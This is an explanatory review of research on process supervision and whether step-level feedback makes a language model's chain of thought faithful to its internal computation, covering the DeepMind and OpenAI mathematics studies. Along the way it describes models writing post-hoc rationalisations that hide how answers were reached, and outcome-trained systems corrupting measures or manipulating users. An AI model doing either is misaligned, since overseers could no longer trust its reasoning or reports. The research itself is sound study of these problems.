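# Limits of process supervision for making a model's written reasoning match its internal computation

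## What step-level feedback rewards and what a faithful trace is

Process supervision trains a language model by giving it feedback on each step of the reasoning it writes before answering. This written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final answer. Researchers took up process supervision mainly to reduce mistakes in the steps, but some also hoped that a model trained to write good steps might write down the reasoning it actually relied on, so that people could learn from the trace how it reached its answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that reasoning people can follow might in the longer term help to detect systems that get appealing results by deceptive means.

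Many papers already treat traces as a true account of the model's computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if the trace did not reflect the model's internal computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

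### How a model writes a trace

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A trace of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 runs of the same network, and the same procedure produces both the reasoning and the final answer.

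Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each run through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds of layer. MLP layers process information at one token position, and attention layers move information between positions. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model immediately completed it with "Austin", and the researchers found an intermediate representation of Texas inside the network. When they suppressed it and activated the representation of California instead, the model wrote "Sacramento", so the model had used a reasoning step that appeared nowhere in its text. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so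 this example shows that hidden steps exist but not how common they are.

According to research surveyed in *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the fixed number of layers in each run caps the length of the chain of reasoning that fits into it. Writing lifts this cap because the trace then works as an external memory. Once "340" is in the text, later runs can pick it up through attention. The survey describes components of the attention layers that specialise in carrying interim results forward like this.

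But Pan and colleagues also describe a model that follows the written procedure while working towards the answer directly from the question. The model can attend to the question as easily as to the steps, and a reader of the finished text cannot tell which one the answer came from.

Training changes a network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to each token of a worked solution to a problem. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. Uesato and colleagues used a simple form called expert iteration, in which the model produces 96 attempts, a selection rule keeps good ones, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those. In each case the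 signal comes from text, but the parameters it changes govern both the text and the hidden computation.

A model's account of its reasoning can differ from its internal computation even in simple addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so it isn't strictly a reasoning trace, but the same worry applies to traces because models also learn to write those from human text.

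### Grading answers and grading steps

Process supervision requires judging every step of a solution, whereas outcome supervision requires checking only the final answer, which for school mathematics a program can do by comparing two numbers. Uesato and colleagues showed human annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and had them mark the first step with a major mistake. Earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Later projects often use other models as the annotators. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions also counts as process-based in this scheme, since the model learns from the steps as well as the answer.

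People cannot grade every trace a model writes during training, so researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the grades. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on whether final answers are correct, and after each step it estimates the probability that the solution will end in the correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels for individual steps, and after each step it estimates whether the steps so far are correct. Researchers use these scores to pick the best of several solutions or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

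### Correct, plausible, faithful

Step labels record whether each step is correct. The corresponding measure is trace error, which Uesato and colleagues define as the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. They leave out solutions with wrong answers because those are easy to catch and discard, whereas a wrong step in a solution with the right answer tends to go unnoticed.

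Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They were writing about explanations of language systems in general, before reasoning traces became common. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human grades therefore measure plausibility and cannot supply a training signal for faithfulness.

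In mathematics, an annotator with a reference solution can verify that a step such as 17 × 4 = 68 is correct, not just find it convincing. But checking the arithmetic doesn't show how the model came to write that step.

Plausible traces can mislead even on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) put 4,834 pairs of reversed yes-or-no questions to 15 leading models of the time and one pretrained model. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned from the two hemispheres and correctly said no. Asked the reverse, it mostly said no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace looks logical on its own, but no consistent rule of reasoning would produce both. The share of pairs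 with this pattern ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suspect that the models lean towards yes or no before they start reasoning and then build a case for that answer. They also allow that the wording of a question may instead change which facts a model recalls. A model that passes their test may still be unfaithful, since consistent behaviour is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

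Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace matches the computation that produced the answer. No trace can match it perfectly, because any explanation simplifies and so loses information, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. Barez and colleagues set a more workable standard, under which a trace should identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the answer, but can leave out the rest. They break this down into four conditions: each step should matter to the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, the trace should leave out no critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound.

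Barez and colleagues concede that the soundness condition is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. It is clearer to leave soundness out of the definition of faithfulness and treat it as part of correctness. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They compare traces with signals from inside the model, and count a trace as faithful but wrong when it names the same wrong intermediate fact that the model's internal state holds.

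The opposite case, a correct trace that is not faithful, matters most for process supervision. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes one common form, usually called post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model constructs steps to justify a predetermined answer. Every step in such a trace may be true.

### Two models that multiply 17 by 24

Suppose two models receive the problem 17 × 24, and both write the following:

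- 17 × 20 = 340
- 17 × 4 = 68
- 340 + 68 = 408

Model A gets its answer from the steps. To write the sum, its attention layers retrieve 340 and 68 from the text, and later layers add them. Model B computes 408 internally, directly from 17 and 24, and this computation need not go through 340 and 68. It also writes out the steps because worked solutions in its training data include them.

Every line is correct, so an annotator rightly gives both models full marks. Both also pass a check of the final answer and a process reward model. The two texts are identical, so no score computed from the text alone can be higher for Model A.

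Now someone stops each model after the second line, replaces 68 with 78, and lets it continue. Model A adds 340 and 78 and answers 418, while Model B still answers 408.

The edit reveals causal dependence, meaning that changing the written steps changes the answer accordingly. Researchers like this property because they can test it from outside, by editing the text and reading the answer. Most other aspects of faithfulness are harder to test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to use proxies. Each proxy has its own assumptions, and the results can differ between tasks and models.

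Dependence is only part of faithfulness. In a 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues call a trace causal if changing or removing its steps would change the output, and point out that such a trace may leave out other things that mattered. If the prompt had included a remark that a colleague got 418, a model might write 78 in the second line to reach that sum, and then add up its lines exactly as Model A does. Its answer would depend on its steps, but the trace would not mention the colleague's remark, which was the reason for the wrong step.

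The word "accordingly" in the definition also matters. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that some models answer more accurately after meaningless filler, such as a fixed list of animal names, with gains of up to 13 percentage points. Deleting the filler can change an answer even though the filler contains no information about the problem, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. An answer of exactly 418 is much better evidence, because it is what the edited steps add up to. An unchanged 408 doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored its steps, since it might have read them, noticed that 17 × 4 is not 78, and corrected the slip.

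Model B is realistic. Baherwani and colleagues also made models answer multiplication problems immediately, without written reasoning. A model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve under that condition. After seeing ten examples, one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, got 90.6% of the problems right. The paper's main experiments use four-digit numbers, which are far harder to multiply than 17 × 24. Training can also teach a model to do internally a computation it used to write out. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a two-layer model that learned to multiply four-digit numbers while the researchers removed more of the written steps after each round of training. By the end, it wrote no steps and got every answer right, whereas the same kind of model got less than 1% right with ordinary fine-tuning.

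Hong and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the 17 × 24 one on three real models. They had the models solve two-digit multiplications by long multiplication, altered one of the two partial products by up to 9 in either direction, and checked whether the sum changed by the same amount. They used the results to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity just before it writes the sum and predicts whether the sum will come from the written numbers. In 23.6% of its solutions, Qwen3-8B wrote partial products that added up to its stated answer, but the probe indicated that the answer came from direct recall. For Gemma2-9B the figure was 15.8%. These cases made up about 29% and 23%, respectively, of the solutions whose partial products added up to the stated answer.

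These are small models, and the figures are estimates. Across the study's tasks, the probe was right 83 to 91% of the time on held-out cases, and the label "direct recall" covers every sum that did not follow the edit. Given those limits, most of the tidy solutions from these two models came from something like Model A, and a substantial minority from something like Model B. An annotator reading the solutions could not have told which were which.

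None of this settles whether long training with step rewards produces models that get their answers from the steps they write. When a problem needs more serial steps than fit into one forward pass, a model has to use what it has written, and rewarding correct steps could plausibly strengthen that habit. But on a problem like 17 × 24, correct steps earn the same reward whether or not the model uses them to get its answer.

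## DeepMind's 2022 comparison of step and answer feedback on school mathematics

AI safety researchers discussed the difference between supervising a process and supervising its outcome before anyone tested it on language models. Stuhlmüller and Byun set it out in the Ought essay *The spectrum* (2022), also known as "Supervise process, not outcomes". The writer Holden Karnofsky also took up the idea. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, he got it mainly from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback.

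Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and its parts, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. They give two reasons to train AI in a similar way. Some outcomes, such as the accuracy of a forecast for the next few decades, are known too late to train on. It may also eventually be easier for a capable system trained on an outcome measure to corrupt the measure than to do the task well.

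Uesato and colleagues illustrate the second argument with an assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction, which might push users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead grade each action on its own merits, an action gets no extra reward for later changing the users. This argument is about the model's actions, and it does not require the model's written reasoning to accurately describe its computation.

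Ought's standard for a process-based system is also much stricter than step grading. It requires each component to have a role that people understand and to be trained on how well it fills that role. By this standard, neural networks are always partly outcome-based, because training sets the weights in every layer to whatever makes the whole network perform well.

A more immediate reason for DeepMind's experiment was that language models were reaching right answers by wrong reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had already noticed this in solutions to school mathematics. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a model on its own reasoning whenever it led to the correct answer, and found that sampling more randomly produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. For problems the model failed, they also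 gave it the correct answer, had it write a justification, and trained it on that text as if it had never seen the answer, which amounts to training on post-hoc rationalisations. DeepMind adopted STaR's filtering by correct answers as its purest form of outcome supervision.

### How the experiment worked

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had commissioned from human writers. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a written solution and a whole-number answer.

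Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model from two starting points. They fine-tuned an "imitation" version on the human solutions, which counts as process supervision. They gave a "prompted" version only five worked examples, so nearly everything it learned afterwards came from its own attempts and the final answers.

The team tested 91 candidate annotators for the step labels and accepted 21. The annotators looked for the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that states something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct answer. After the team removed unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels remained. These solutions all came from problems on which the imitation model's most common answer was wrong, because the team wanted to spend its annotation budget on hard cases.

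The team trained the PRM on these labels. The ORM needed no annotators, because every step in a solution was labelled "correct" or "incorrect" according to the final answer. However, the step-labelled dataset was so small that the team started the PRM from the ORM's parameters, which had already been trained on answer labels.

At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. Without a reward model, the researchers took the most common answer and picked a random solution that reached it. With a reward model, they used reranking, which meant weighting each solution's vote by its score and then choosing the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

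They also ran up to five rounds of expert iteration, with a different selection rule for each kind of reward:

- Answer-only training kept solutions with the correct final answer.
- ORM training kept the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions.
- PRM training generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there.

Finally, annotators checked 200 correct-answer solutions from each of ten models, with two people rating each solution, to estimate trace error.

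### Similar answers, different steps

| Training | Choice of solution | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Prompted, then answer-only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Prompted, then answer-only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompted, then ORM training | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
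| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then answer-only | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation, then ORM training | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM training | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Without a reward model, imitation and answer-only training gave almost the same final-answer error, although answer-only training needed far less labelling. But when the answer-trained model got the right answer, 19.8% of its solutions contained a mistake in the steps, compared with 11.4% for the imitation model.

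The ranges reflect disagreement between the two raters. The low figure includes only solutions in which both found a mistake, and the high figure includes those in which either did. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually results from an obvious bad step, while mistakes in solutions with right answers are subtler. They print five randomly chosen "trace errors" and consider one of them a correct solution in which the rater had objected to a blank line.

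Even so, the imitation model did better than the answer-trained model on both the strict and the lenient count, with and without ORM reranking. The direction of the difference is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

The evidence that human step labels helped is much weaker. The lowest trace error, 3.4%, came from a model trained and reranked with the ORM, which was itself trained without step labels. Using the PRM for both gave 3.8%. ORM training also reduced trace error to 5.5% for the prompted model, which used no human solutions beyond its five examples. The team concluded that low trace error requires either process-based feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

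### Why the answer-trained reward model judged steps

The ORM's success surprised the researchers, so they compared its predictions with both sets of labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

The two kinds of label often differ. If a solution first goes wrong in its fourth line, an annotator would mark the first three steps correct, but they are labelled "incorrect" in the ORM's training data. A reader of those three lines cannot foresee the mistake, which could partly explain why the ORM was closer to the step labels. It cannot be the full explanation, because the ORM was also closer to them on the last line, where the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step.

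Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. This is plausible for models of the time, since a smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer without any steps. But a reward model that is good at solving problems without a chain of thought could check the answer directly and would have less need to read the steps. Uesato and colleagues also warned that the ORM's agreement with step labels might be specific to mathematics.

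### What trace error catches and what it misses

One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The answer-trained model correctly answered 12, but its solution included the statements that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks" every day and that "there are 2 days in a day". This solution passes an answer check, but an annotator who reads the steps rejects it. Catching such errors is an improvement for a pupil trying to learn from the explanation.

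But the rejected trace might still be fairly faithful. It contains the calculations 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, and the model may well have used them to reach 12 despite the nonsense around them.

Another printed solution concerns a class with 30 boys, three times as many girls and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. The model wrote repeatedly that there were 3 boys. It then calculated 3 × 30 = 90 girls and added 90, 30 and 3 to get the correct total of 123, using 30 as the number of boys instead of 3. The 30 could have come from the question or from an earlier line of the trace.

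To find out, the researchers would have had to change a step and check whether the answer changed, which they did not do. Annotators and reward models only read the text, so the fall in trace error from 19.8% to 3.4% shows that the later models wrote fewer wrong steps, but not how many of those models worked like Model B in the previous section.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) later ran a test of this kind in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut a trace off at every token and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. The answer's dependence on the trace fell in 19 tasks, and in 18 it was close to zero by the end of training. The tasks were different and the model was much smaller, so the figures do not apply to DeepMind's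 experiment. But they show that a model can improve its answers without relying more on its written reasoning.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome feedback to differ less in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Suppose half of a model's solutions to a problem have correct traces. These solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time, and those with flawed traces reach it 10% of the time. If researchers keep only the solutions with right answers, 90% of those will have correct traces, so training on them improves the model's steps without anyone grading them.

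Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that answer rewards favour correct reasoning traces if those traces are more likely than flawed ones to end in the right answer. Their proof covers a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. Let p be the share of traces that are correct, α the chance that a correct trace ends in the right answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and σ the spread of the rewards. For large groups, the average training signal is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct traces and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed ones. When α is larger than β, the signal is positive for correct traces and negative for flawed ones.

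If α and β are equal, the signal disappears. This would happen with a model that works out its answer internally and is equally likely to be right whatever it writes. If β is larger than α, answer rewards favour bad behaviour. The DeepMind team gives the example of manipulation, which may raise the satisfaction users report.

Even in mathematics, rewarding only final answers removes flawed reasoning slowly. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way and used a smaller model to grade its reasoning traces. Among solutions with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose steadily, but a substantial fraction still contained flawed reasoning when the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, likewise found right answers with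 flawed deductions across models, datasets and sampling methods.

One reason may be that models can recall answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that jump to the correct result without a valid derivation. They made the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had made such a jump, compared with 63% for problems where its reasoning was flawed in other ways. The researchers suspect memorisation but have only a correlation. Their test provides evidence that the model could have reached the answer without its written reasoning, which grading that reasoning cannot show.

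OpenAI followed the DeepMind study with a much larger set of 800,000 step labels. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also says it is unknown how broadly the results will generalise beyond mathematics.

Uesato and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations, and they never claim that their training made traces faithful. They say this caution matters most where a model might deceive. They make one exception, for strictly modular systems such as *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022), which alternates between selecting facts and drawing a conclusion from them. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model had no such separation, so nothing forced it to get the answer from what it had written.

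## OpenAI's 800,000 step labels and the claim of an alignment benefit

In May 2023, half a year after DeepMind's comparison, OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a similar study with about 80 times as many step labels. This time, step feedback clearly led to better final answers. The researchers argued that it also had advantages for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Their argument was about models that learn to reason from step feedback, but their experiments used it only to train the reward models that judged the solutions.

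### How OpenAI collected the labels

The researchers started from a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained on human preferences. They used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than the school word problems DeepMind had used. One version of GPT-4, the generator, wrote all the solutions for the main experiment, one step per line, and human annotators marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral.

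A positive step was correct and moved the solution forward, while a negative step was wrong or unreasonable. The main text of Lightman and colleagues' paper describes neutral steps as ambiguous, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid, while the appendix describes them as correct steps that make no progress. The difference matters little, because counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive changed the final results by less than one percentage point.

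A reward model learns little from obvious errors, so the team mostly showed annotators "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which had an incorrect final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must therefore have misjudged at least one step in each. The team collected most of the labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds, so that each new batch contained solutions the latest version had misjudged. The finished dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Nearly three quarters of the labelled steps are correct, but only about 14% of the solutions end in the right answer.

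In this main phase, annotators stopped at the first mistake, which kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback imply that every step is fine. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, but step labels also show where the first one is. Stopping early also limits the labelling work, since an annotator without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

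### From step scores to a solution score

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the PRM's probabilities for the individual steps to get one score for the whole solution, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. For a solution with five steps, the calculation might be:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.97 ≈ 0.54

The doubtful fourth step causes most of the drop in the score, as the other four alone would give 0.89. But a solution with twenty steps that each score 0.97 also gets 0.54, although none of its steps looks doubtful. The researchers acknowledge this slight bias against long solutions. They also tried using the lowest step score, which would be 0.60 for the short solution and 0.97 for the long one, and got almost the same accuracy overall.

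### A better judge of solutions

For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. For each problem, a reward model picked the solution it scored highest (best-of-N selection), and a program checked the final answer. With the PRM, 78.2% of the chosen answers were correct.

The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of candidates. A larger pool contains more good solutions, but also more bad ones that the reward model might score highly. On the easiest problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew, while the PRM's did not.

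This comparison was not quite fair to either method. The PRM was trained on hard, specially selected solutions, while the ORM was trained on a random sample at least ten times as large. The ORM's automatic labels also marked solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM took the place of the human annotators. It labelled solutions for reward models built on base models with about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. Three kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions:

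- one received a label for each step, up to the first mistake;
- one received a single label per solution, which was "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step;
- one received a single label based on the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, followed by whole-solution labels from the large PRM and then answer checks. Because the large PRM also produced the step labels, the gap between the first two is good evidence that labels that show where a solution goes wrong help a reward model learn. A small number of step labels also performed about as well as a large number of answer labels, which may explain why DeepMind found similar final-answer results.

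The team used the same setup to test its method of choosing which solutions to label. Focusing on convincing wrong answers made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random, an estimate based on the slopes of two fitted lines. The team also tried retraining the selection model between rounds, as it had done for PRM800K, but this was unstable and brought no further gain.

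Finally, the researchers tested the large reward models on 234 questions from exams newer than GPT-4's training data. The questions came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for university credit, and the AMC mathematics competitions. The generator wrote 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
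| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on all four exams, including physics and chemistry, for which it had no step labels. The ORM did worse than a simple vote on every AP exam. Each exam had only 45 to 84 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but some of what the PRM learned clearly carried over to new questions.

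### The alignment claim

Lightman and colleagues argue for an alignment benefit in two paragraphs of their discussion. They say process supervision directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour. They also expect process supervision to produce more interpretable reasoning, because it encourages models to follow a process that people approve of.

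Safer methods sometimes make a model less capable, and this loss, called an alignment tax, can discourage developers from using them. Because the PRM chose more correct answers than the ORM, the researchers concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that it improves performance. OpenAI limited this conclusion to mathematics in its announcement, but also said that process supervision "directly trains the model" to write reasoning that people endorse.

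Lightman and colleagues used the step labels only to train reward models, and left reinforcement learning of the generator for future work. They trained the generator on its own solutions once, to teach it to put each step on a new line. For that training they kept only solutions with the correct final answer, so the only feedback on the generator's own reasoning was based on outcomes.

Best-of-N selection can find correct solutions that the generator rarely produces. The generator correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° in about one attempt in a thousand, and the PRM picked out a correct derivation of −√3 from 1,860 candidates. But the generator had already written that derivation, so choosing it could not change how the generator had arrived at the answer. Selection might still favour solutions whose answers depend on their written steps, if those tend to score higher, but nobody tested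 whether they do.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a similar objection to OpenAI's announcement, pointing out that the experiments were about capabilities and supported the safety benefit only by analogy.

The claim of a "negative alignment tax" has the same limitation. It is based on a comparison of two ways of choosing among finished solutions, and it leaves out the cost of the human labels, which the ORM did not need. The comparison does not show whether a model trained to get high PRM scores would answer as well as one trained on final answers. Researchers later studied that question by using PRMs as training rewards.

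Some evidence suggests that training a model to write checkable solutions can make it less accurate. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a model rewarded for correct solutions that a smaller model rated as convincing. People could check these solutions more easily than those of a model trained only for correct answers, but fewer of them were correct. The paper calls this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The experiment used no step labels, so it doesn't refute the earlier claim, but it does show that an advantage in selecting solutions may not carry over to training the model that writes them.

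Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from an account of how the model reasoned. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes splitting the work between two models. One is trained only to solve problems, and a "translator" rewrites its solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping its answer. A reader could verify every line of the translation, but the first model had produced the answer before the translator wrote any of them.

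### Right answers are a weak test of step checking

The 78.2% measures final-answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues did not have people check the steps of the chosen solutions, so they have no figure comparable to DeepMind's for trace error.

A PRM can be good at finding mistakes without being especially good at picking right answers. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained two small PRMs, one on PRM800K's human labels and the other on a larger set of automatic labels. To label a step automatically, they had a model finish the solution several times from that point and checked whether it reached the right answer. On a test of finding the first wrong step, the PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100 and the other scored 40.1. But when each PRM chose among eight solutions, the one trained on human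 labels was right slightly less often, 64.9% of the time against 65.9%. Taking the most common answer gave 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N selection rewards a PRM for accepting a solution that has flawed steps but a correct answer. They also found that many existing PRMs gave their lowest score to the final answer line, which suggests that these models had partly shifted from checking steps to checking answers. These findings reflect well on PRM800K as training data for finding mistakes, but the accuracy of the selected answers is poor evidence about the quality of their steps.

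### What the annotators endorsed

GPT-4's solutions to these problems often sound like someone thinking aloud. The solution to the tangent problem includes lines such as "I recall that sin 180° = 0 and cos 180° = −1". An annotator can confirm both values but cannot tell whether the model retrieved them at that point or needed them to reach −√3.

In its instructions for the main phase of labelling, OpenAI asked for steps that were correct and that "a smart human might try". It also required the final answer to follow clearly from the earlier reasoning. This requirement is useful because it rules out a sudden jump to the right result, but it concerns only whether the answer follows logically from the text, as it does in Model B's solution to 17 × 24.

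Lightman and colleagues are probably right that step feedback would make reasoning more interpretable, in the sense that people could follow the text more easily. Training on these labels would discourage gibberish and unexplained leaps. But their description of models "following" a chain of thought that people endorse is a problem, because the endorsement covers only the text.

### Steps that people cannot check

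OpenAI showed annotators the problem, the model's steps and the correct final answer, which it included because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings. Uesato and colleagues had also given their annotators a reference solution, but OpenAI left this out to avoid biasing annotators towards one method.

In the main phase, 87% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, and annotators could tell from the answer key that these contained a mistake. The key would have helped less when flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, which is the case that trace error measures. PRM800K also contains relatively few solutions with correct answers.

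In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how an answer key affects language models' judgements of the steps in a solution. Eight models looked for errors in 237 solutions to difficult physics questions. Giving them the correct answer raised their detection rate by 30 percentage points for solutions with wrong answers, but there was no evidence that it helped with the 24 solutions that had right answers and flawed reasoning.

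The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. In 55% of the cases where a model had identified the exact first error, it now accepted the solution. People may be less easily swayed, and OpenAI's annotators had correct answers, so this result only suggests how such labels could go wrong.

OpenAI's instructions also limited how difficult a step could be. To give a step the best label, an annotator had to be able to verify it in about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer if they were rusty on the topic. If checking it required pencil and paper, they were to mark it as bad because the model had not explained it well enough. A correct step can therefore receive a negative label because it is hard for people to check. The team also discarded labels from tasks that annotators could not complete. A model trained on this dataset would learn to write steps its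 annotators understand.

The PRM also accepted some mistakes that a hurried reader might miss. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator answered 1/6, and the PRM gave the solution a high score. The generator had counted one way to return each of the five colours, out of 30 possible exchanges, but Bob has two balls of the colour he received, so the correct answer is 1/3.

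Experts also struggle to label steps when the problems get harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first error in solutions to problems of varying difficulty. The annotators hesitated so much when unsure of the right approach that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed on a label. Step checking was most needed on the hardest problems, where agreement was also hardest to reach. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with a flawed step rose from 3.5% on school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad problems.

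Labelling takes even longer for proofs by more capable models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling 1,860 steps from olympiad-level solutions took more than 500 hours of human work, including several rounds of review. That is about 16 minutes per step, compared with the 30 seconds in OpenAI's instructions. A leading open PRM scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, but only 37.3 on these solutions. The weaker checkers in the study failed mostly because they accepted nearly every step, so if they had been used to train a model, they would have rewarded wrong steps at almost the same rate as correct ones.

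## The argument that feedback on text cannot fix the computation

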